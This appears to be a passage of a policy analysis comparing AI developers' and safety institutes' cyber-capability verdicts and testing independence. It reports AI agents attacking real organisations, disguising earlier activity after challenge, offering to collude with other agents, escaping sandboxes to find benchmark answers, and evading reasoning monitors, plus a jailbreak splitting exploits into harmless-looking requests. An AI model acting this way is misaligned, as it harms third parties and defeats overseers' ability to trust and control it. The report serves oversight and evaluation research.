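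On 30 July, Anthropic gave a similar explanation, saying that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

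Anthropic had tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also showed pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

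Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. The restart experiments are better evidence than the model's own statements, and they count against the idea that it simply made a mistake. They cannot show exactly what it believed, and Anthropic described its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak.

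Neither company's explanation necessarily applies to the UK AISI case. Anthropic stressed that in the partner incidents Claude never tried to hide what it had done and never coordinated with other agents. UK AISI, however, reported that an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same problem. Anthropic left the UK AISI case out of its assessment and planned to study it separately. On 23 October, UK AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

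### Ability and conduct

A cyber capability test measures what a model can do, so testers switch off filters, give generous budgets and reward persistence. Finding out what a model will do unasked requires nearly the opposite: ordinary instructions, clear limits, and a setting the model takes to be real. UK AISI designed its July test to measure capability, but also learned something by accident about what a model will do unasked.

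The accident shows that this conduct can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. UK AISI thought near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, though some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed. Ordinary users also don't spend days telling a model without safeguards to break into networks. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main partner incidents.

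Those classifiers are filters around the model and were never supposed to be the only thing stopping it from attacking third parties, so switching them off doesn't explain the conduct. UK AISI said it had previously been unclear that a model with alignment training needed to be told not to carry out such attacks.

The incidents also provide evidence about ability that the planned tests could not. In 2024 UK AISI left social engineering out of its automated tasks, and its ranges consist of systems it built to be breakable. In the partner case, Mythos 5 got into a real company's database without human help. In the British case, it tried to manipulate real people and failed, although UK AISI said the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

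### How the incidents changed Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic kept its cyber tier the same but changed its verdict on misalignment, the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting against its developer's intentions.

In June, Anthropic assessed that risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The June card's summary originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the detailed section. On 24 July, six days before the first Claude disclosures, Anthropic again described Fable 5's risk as very low in the card for Claude Opus 5. It raised the assessment to low in its August Risk Report and kept it there in the card for the 5.1 models, published on 1 September. Anthropic attributed the higher assessment to increased uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

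Those evaluations were UK AISI's own test and a set of tests built by a partner. Anthropic regularly ran the partner's tests before releases, but in an environment it had not built. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the Risk Report, identifies UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 as the proximate cause of the changes. Anthropic wrote in the 5.1 card that external evaluators had caught the recent cases. This is accurate for UK AISI's case, but by Anthropic's own account it found the partner incidents itself, by going back through transcripts. Its internal audits before release had not warned of UK AISI's case or the partner incidents.

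Anthropic maintained in the Risk Report that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It did not say the incidents had shown its models to be more dangerous. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, points out that Anthropic had not yet reviewed UK AISI's transcripts at that time. So the institute seems to have influenced the rating through its public report, before Anthropic had examined the evidence behind that report.

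The change is small, and it did not stop Anthropic from releasing the 5.1 models. It may also be out of date, because Anthropic published its full assessment of the partner incidents after the September card and judged them more severe than anything it had reported in earlier cards. That assessment makes "very low" harder to defend, and a case for moving beyond "low" would have to start from it. METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

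According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules. Testers should have no internet access by default, confirm beforehand that a task is solvable, state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen. UK AISI announced similar changes to its own tests. These rules should make accidents rarer, but an agent may behave better when it is told its limits and monitored live. The safer tests could therefore reveal less by chance about how agents behave, so testers will have to study that behaviour deliberately.

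### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 the strongest on cyber of any model it had released. In June it had compared Mythos 5 with every model it had evaluated, so the new wording does not rule out a stronger unreleased model.

Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. It wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, so the Firefox test can hardly measure further progress. It achieved the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 13, and averaged 12.61 stages on ExploitBench, up from 10.75. It was no better at finding flaws, causing a crash or better in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5.

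Anthropic kept the model in Tier 1 but wrote that it was getting closer to Tier 2 and completing more tasks autonomously. Anthropic said it had not yet seen novel offensive capability, so the verdict again depends on what "novel" means. It discussed the summer's incidents as an alignment issue, not as evidence about the tier, even though in one of them a Claude model carried out an unaided attack on a real organization.

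Fable 5.1 has much the same safeguards as Fable 5. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, but it now lets anyone look for them in source code, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders. Anthropic nevertheless repeated its conclusion that the public version gives no more cyber help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently trigger in its capability tests. Those tests mostly require exploits, so Fable 5.1 may well be more helpful than Opus 4.8 to someone who only wants to find flaws in open-source code. The underlying model caused crashes in 79% of OSS-Fuzz trials, compared with 62% for Opus 4.8.

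The card's cyber chapter contains no results from UK AISI, and the institute has published no capability test of the 5.1 models. Anthropic gave no reason. The pause in outside testing may have left too little time, because Anthropic announced that testing had resumed only one day before the release. Private companies tested the safeguards instead. One, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone. But in four sessions its testers got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical pieces.

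To test conduct, Anthropic added audit scenarios in which a model cannot complete its task without leaving its sandbox, and found Mythos 5.1 significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to leave. In a later recreation of the most serious partner incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show what they would do in a real network if they wrongly concluded that it was a simulation.

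### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cyber verdict on Astra addressed the model's own conduct. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, its *Path to Astra* listed two routes to severe harm that safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorized actions. Six months earlier, in February, OpenAI had narrowed the protections its framework seemed to require against a High model's own misbehavior.

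Among the results that led to the rating, OpenAI reported that Astra had built a complete browser exploit that reached the computer running the browser, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. GPT-5.5 had produced no complete exploit in OpenAI's comparable test in April.

Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra averaged 100% on its network attack and vulnerability challenges, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score barely changed, at 52% against 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating, which is defined in terms of hardened targets. The targets and budgets probably differed, and OpenAI's rating is favored because a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed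 one. UK AISI has published no capability test of Astra that could help resolve the disagreement.

UK AISI did publish a test of GPT-6 Astra's conduct on 28 September, 25 days after the release. It reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which spread harmful code through software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had been more reassuring, reporting that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

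Both statements can be true, because a model can become more obedient in general and still be worse in a particular situation. OpenAI averaged over many kinds of restriction, while UK AISI looked at one kind of attack, the one that had surprised it in July. For cyber risk the particular situation matters more, because a single successful attack of this kind could reach many organizations. OpenAI had become more cautious by then, and in a 9 September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

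Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not settle such questions. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when testers told it to try. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the partner's test, because the model's reasoning led them to also classify the setting as simulated.

### Later models without a published institute test

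As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's list of posts included nothing on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is no separate report from the institute to compare with the developers' verdicts. Results for their predecessors are a weak substitute, since even two checkpoints of Mythos Preview scored differently on the same ranges.

The gap extends beyond these three models. After disclosing its incident on 4 August, UK AISI published posts on conduct, test security and evaluation tools, but no new cyber capability results for any named model, and it has not said why. It had stopped the affected tests and was rebuilding the environment used for them. In a 1 October post on those security changes, it said that work remained.

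## DeepSeek and Kimi models tested by the US institute

CAISI seldom publishes cyber scores from its pre-release tests of American models, but it has published a series of cyber scores for models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, with American models for comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. DeepSeek and Moonshot release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so CAISI can test them without asking the companies. CAISI's results for these models are detailed, but the developers have said little about cyber risk.

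### The first tests, in 2025

In its first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in cyber and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

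On 12 December CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and gave scores on two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
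| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

On these figures, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1 on each benchmark, so "over 20%" was an understatement for cyber.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi led by 14 points on CVE-Bench, which is hard to call modest. CAISI also placed Kimi below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber tasks. GPT-5's lead is clear, but Opus 4 was only 7 points ahead on Cybench, about one standard error for a set of 40 tasks.

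Leaked answers are another source of error. CAISI found that agents in its own Cybench runs had discovered a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. It also described agents searching for flags and walkthroughs online. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers on the internet. Such leaks can inflate scores, and they can also distort a ranking if some models use them more than others.

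### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a harder set of puzzles, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it built from 285 difficult challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 each scored 32%.

CAISI published the GPT-5.5 score eight days after that model's system card, for comparison with a Chinese model. The system card contains no CAISI figure of this kind.

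DeepSeek's 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest with a method from exam statistics. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI can then estimate a model's ability from the tasks it attempted and use that to predict its results on the others. The prediction should be good if models differ mainly in overall strength. It could be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of skills, such as one strong in cryptography but weak at exploiting memory flaws, because the formula has only one number for each model's ability.

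CAISI used the same method to combine nine benchmarks in five domains into one score. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about six in ten tasks of a kind where DeepSeek V4 solves one in ten.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. CAISI weighted five domains equally in that estimate, so cyber makes up only a fifth of it, and gave no separate lag for cyber.

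DeepSeek's technical report presented the model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests rather than from false scores. DeepSeek's report did not include CTF-Archive-Diamond, so it has no score to compare with CAISI's 32%.

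CAISI's summaries also cite no cyber risk verdict from DeepSeek, or from Moonshot on Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI's scores show that these models were well behind the best American ones at hacking puzzles. The scores and the lack of cited verdicts don't establish that the developers considered the models safe or never tested them, since a company can run cyber tests and keep the results private.

The eight-month lag may no longer apply to DeepSeek's newer models. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek second overall in cybersecurity and first among open models, according to the Korean news article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). That ranking came six months after CAISI's April test and used different tasks, so it doesn't show that CAISI was wrong at the time.

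### Kimi K3, July 2026

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. They therefore had to use a hosted version, whose setup limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the 41 tasks of the Chrome exploit test ExploitBench and the simulated company network The Last Ones. The average ExploitBench score for the American models, which the institutes did not name, comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

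| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32% without a full exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate stages. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The gap between zero successes and an average of 20 is too large to be due to chance.

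Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier on the network range than the table suggests. Its average was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also completed the range in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April. But one success is a weak basis for estimating how often it would succeed. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the 11 steps between Kimi K3 and the leaders are harder than the first 17.

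The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the best models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. In April, UK AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to attack such networks. But the two models are not equally dangerous, because Kimi K3's clearest weakness was writing exploits, the ability that most concerned Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

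The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is smaller for an ordinary attacker than it is in the test scores. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Stronger safeguards would have helped only on Moonshot's own service, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI wrote about GLM-5.2.

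The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the weakness in exploits. This is plausible because American developers block much exploit work in their public models, so a company copying their outputs would get few examples of it. The institutes' scores can't confirm this, since they don't show how a model learned what it can do.

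### Moonshot's statement on Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was much more open about cyber risk with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, included a section on cyber, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting flaws with more training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for success. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

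It then measured the effect on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's defenses switched on. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
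| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The smallest number of tasks that fits all four percentages is 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 19 and 17. If the versions were equally good and their results differed on only two tasks, the uncut version would solve both a quarter of the time, so the reduction could be due to chance.

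Counting success within three attempts could also hide a larger drop in single-attempt success. If every task were equally hard, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and a little over 42%. The larger drop would be more useful against an attacker who gets only one try, but Moonshot's figures don't show whether it happened.

The increase from Kimi K3 is much clearer. The released K3.1 Pro solved ten more tasks than K3, if there were 21 in total. News reports such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) led with the reduction, but anyone who switches from K3 to the released model gets one that solves more than twice as many tasks.

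The 81% also can't be compared with the American models' results on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 tasks in the institutes' test, so Moonshot's test was probably easier, at least for that model.

Moonshot concluded that releasing K3.1 Pro would not extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, because the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule is clear, but it would let Moonshot release ever more capable hacking models as long as its closed competitors stayed ahead. It also does not account for the safeguards on the closed models. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a real benefit, but attackers can use the models to search the same code.

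Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights in early November, so either institute could run one now. Such a test could show whether the released model is behind the closed ones, but measuring how much ability Moonshot removed would also require the version from before the removal. The test also wouldn't show how long the reduction lasts, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model on security material again.

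### Testing without the developer's cooperation

When a model's weights are open, CAISI can test exactly what the public gets instead of a pre-release checkpoint. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommended and could publish everything it found. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public tasks.

Elicitation is harder when an institute works alone, because nobody at the developer can point out a bad setting. CAISI checked for such mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, but a model can answer science questions normally and still struggle with unfamiliar hacking tools. CAISI gave every model the same kind of scaffold and budget, which makes the results easier to compare but may not suit each model equally well. Tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 had shown how much a poor match between model and scaffold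 can lower a score.

The results also usually come too late to affect the release. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after the model came out. The Kimi K3 results came before the planned release of the weights, but the institutes had no power to stop the release. Moonshot could have delayed it if they had found something alarming, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

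### Criticism of the comparison between countries

CAISI presents these results as a contest between countries, so its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation treated a low hacking score as a shortcoming. In a system card, a low score is reassuring, because a model that is bad at hacking is less useful to attackers, wherever it comes from. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's security tests supported his warning better than the hacking scores did. In those tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that also focused on how easy Chinese models were to subvert.

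The marketing agency Winsome Marketing objected in a blog post that CAISI had chosen the benchmarks, their weights and the American models for comparison, and that these choices shape the conclusion. The agency has no special expertise in AI testing, but the objection is sound. According to its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by result. This partly answers the objection, though CAISI did not present it as a reply. It rules out dropping tests on which the Chinese model did well, but CAISI could still have chosen a set that favored American models from the start.

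CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also credited Kimi K2 Thinking with advancing the open-weight frontier. These findings make deliberate bias in the scores less likely.

The comparison also mixes nationality with openness, which is a more serious problem for judging cyber risk. The Chinese models CAISI tested have open weights, while the best American ones are closed. In the 2025 table, the American open-weight model, gpt-oss, beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both cyber tests, and did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on one and worse on the other. An attacker who wanted a model without enforceable safeguards could therefore have chosen an American or a Chinese one with similar results. By July 2026,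 the most capable open-weight models in the institutes' tests were Chinese, but their safeguards were still unenforceable because their weights were open.

In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared their spread to that of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and found that their behavior and security properties may differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss. Any model could have a hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances, and CTF scores would not reveal it. But public weights let outside researchers look for such behavior in ways they cannot with a closed American model.

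## How independent the two judgments are

CAISI can download a Chinese model's weights and test them without anyone's permission. For closed American models, both institutes need the developer to give them access, and the developer often sees the results before the public does. This affects how much weight to give agreement between an institute and a developer. If two testers each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. But if the same cause makes both fail, both will miss it one time in five, and the second test adds nothing.

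The two judgments have some causes in common. Institutes and developers both often test unfinished checkpoints. Irregular helped write UK AISI's harder CTFs, built private challenges with Anthropic and tests OpenAI's models, so a type of attack that its staff overlooked could be missing from all three sets of results. The two sides may even report the same experiment, as Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview and UK AISI's first post probably did on network attacks.

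### What is public about the terms

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

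CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agency also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website that month without explanation.

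President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved more of this work out of public view. It directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalized the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

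Most of what outsiders know about the terms on which UK AISI tests models comes from the tests themselves. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the institute had only "maximally shallow access" to the June version of that model, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This inference from silence is weak, but either Anthropic or the institute could have settled the question in one sentence. By 2026 the institute was working with fewer restrictions. For example, it had a GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests.

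| Term | US AISI and CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of access | A "limited period" in 2024; up to 30 days under the 2026 framework | A "limited period" in 2024 |
| Model version | Pre-release checkpoints, sometimes the launch version | Pre-release checkpoints, sometimes the launch version |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Reduced or switched off in several 2026 tests |
| Confidentiality | Nondisclosure terms and classified testing | Often keeps findings private, citing security and intellectual property |
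| Developer's review of drafts | No published rule | No published rule |
| Right to publish | No published rule; White House pause reported in June 2026 | No published rule |

The last two rows matter most for independence, but they contain the least information. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer can block a report, only correct factual errors in it, or do neither.

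### Who sees the findings first

In 2024 the institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before each model came out, then published them 28 days after the upgraded Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. Sharing findings early lets a developer fix a problem before anyone exploits it. But the developers could also have adjusted their verdicts to fit the findings they knew the institutes would publish, and because the institutes published later, they could have read the system cards before finishing their reports.

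The o1 case suggests that neither side did much to make its judgment agree with the other's. OpenAI had the institutes' initial findings, yet the two sides published conflicting rankings of o1 and o1-preview. If they had been trying to agree, they would probably have removed that conflict before publishing.

The risk has since changed, because developers now report more of the institutes' findings in their own cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for instance, included UK AISI's scores but none of CAISI's. When a card is the only public source for an institute's finding, as is often the case for CAISI's cyber tests of American models, the company being assessed decides how much of it to include.

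### Results that may be missing

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, but had published reports on only a few. This matters little if the unpublished results resemble the published ones, but if unwelcome results are withheld, the public record will make developers' verdicts look more reliable than they are.

An invented example shows how much selective publication could matter. Suppose the institutes run 100 tests, of which 80 support the developer's verdict and 20 contradict it, and they publish three-quarters of the supporting results and one-quarter of the contradicting ones. Readers would see 60 supporting reports and 5 contradicting ones, so the verdicts would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 20%. Of the 35 unpublished results, 15 (43%) would contradict the developer. If the institutes did filter results this way,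 the lack of a published report on a model would be weak evidence against the developer's verdict.

The government can also filter which results are published. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

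The pause was not complete. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July, a few weeks after the reported instruction. The assessment found the model well behind American ones. This is the kind of exception we would expect if the administration was choosing which results to publish by whether they suited its policy, but one case doesn't prove that it was.

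The US government may also have reduced what UK AISI could test. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, says the administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and dropped the request by October. The request could help explain why UK AISI has published no capability results for the latest American models. The institute's July incident, after which it had to rebuild a test environment, is at least as good an explanation.

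Institutes also withhold results for reasons other than protecting a developer. UK AISI published its cyber findings on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 but withheld its biology findings on both. It gave no reason in either case, but detailed biology findings could plausibly help someone misuse a model.

There is good evidence that developers have no strong veto over what the institutes publish. The institutes have published many findings unfavourable to developers, including those on the upgraded Sonnet's weak safeguards and GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. UK AISI also left little time for negotiation over the July incident, publishing its report the day after it told OpenAI, which OpenAI says was on 3 August. The incident embarrassed the institute as well as the developers, though, so publishing the report was also against its own interest.

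UK AISI has disputed a developer's interpretation too, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. After its October analysis of that incident, the institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Developers also publish some unwelcome findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

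Almost all of these examples concern safeguards or conduct. A developer can repair a weak safeguard before release and present the finding as proof that outside testing works. A finding that a model's cyber ability exceeds the developer's verdict is harder for the developer to deal with, because it calls for a different decision. Neither institute has published a clear finding of that kind. This may be because the verdicts were about right or because such findings stayed private.

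### What each party stands to gain

A lower cyber rating lets a developer release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions, which gives it a commercial reason to read weak results generously. But a company can also gain attention by describing a model as too dangerous to release, as critics alleged Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Accepting voluntary government tests also gives companies a better argument against a law that would require them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first US agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a contested California bill.

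The institutes depend on developers for continued access to their models. After the summer incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers and handles their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Both had sound safety reasons. But scope, internet access and safeguards also determine how much ability a test can reveal, so a tester that annoys a developer risks having to run a less revealing test, even if nobody makes a threat.

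In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Government institutes do well on financial independence because taxpayers fund them, but less well on operational independence because they cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's help. The need for access gives institutes an incentive to be lenient, while public funding creates the opposite incentive, because alarming results can help an institute justify its budget.

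The US institute is also under pressure from its own government. The Commerce Department has made it the AI industry's main contact for testing, a role that requires good relations with the companies it tests. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that some people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. By October the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

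Some critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead the center to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought it might bring more influence and money. The center is short of money, with a regular budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Political pressure could also make its results too harsh, at least for a company the administration dislikes. The published record contains no sign that anyone changed a score for either reason.

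When the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model involved a few days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its work had little influence on the decision. UK AISI has closer ties to its government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties give its findings a better chance of affecting policy, but they also connect the institute more closely to policies that its findings might reflect badly on.

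### METR's review of Anthropic's conclusion

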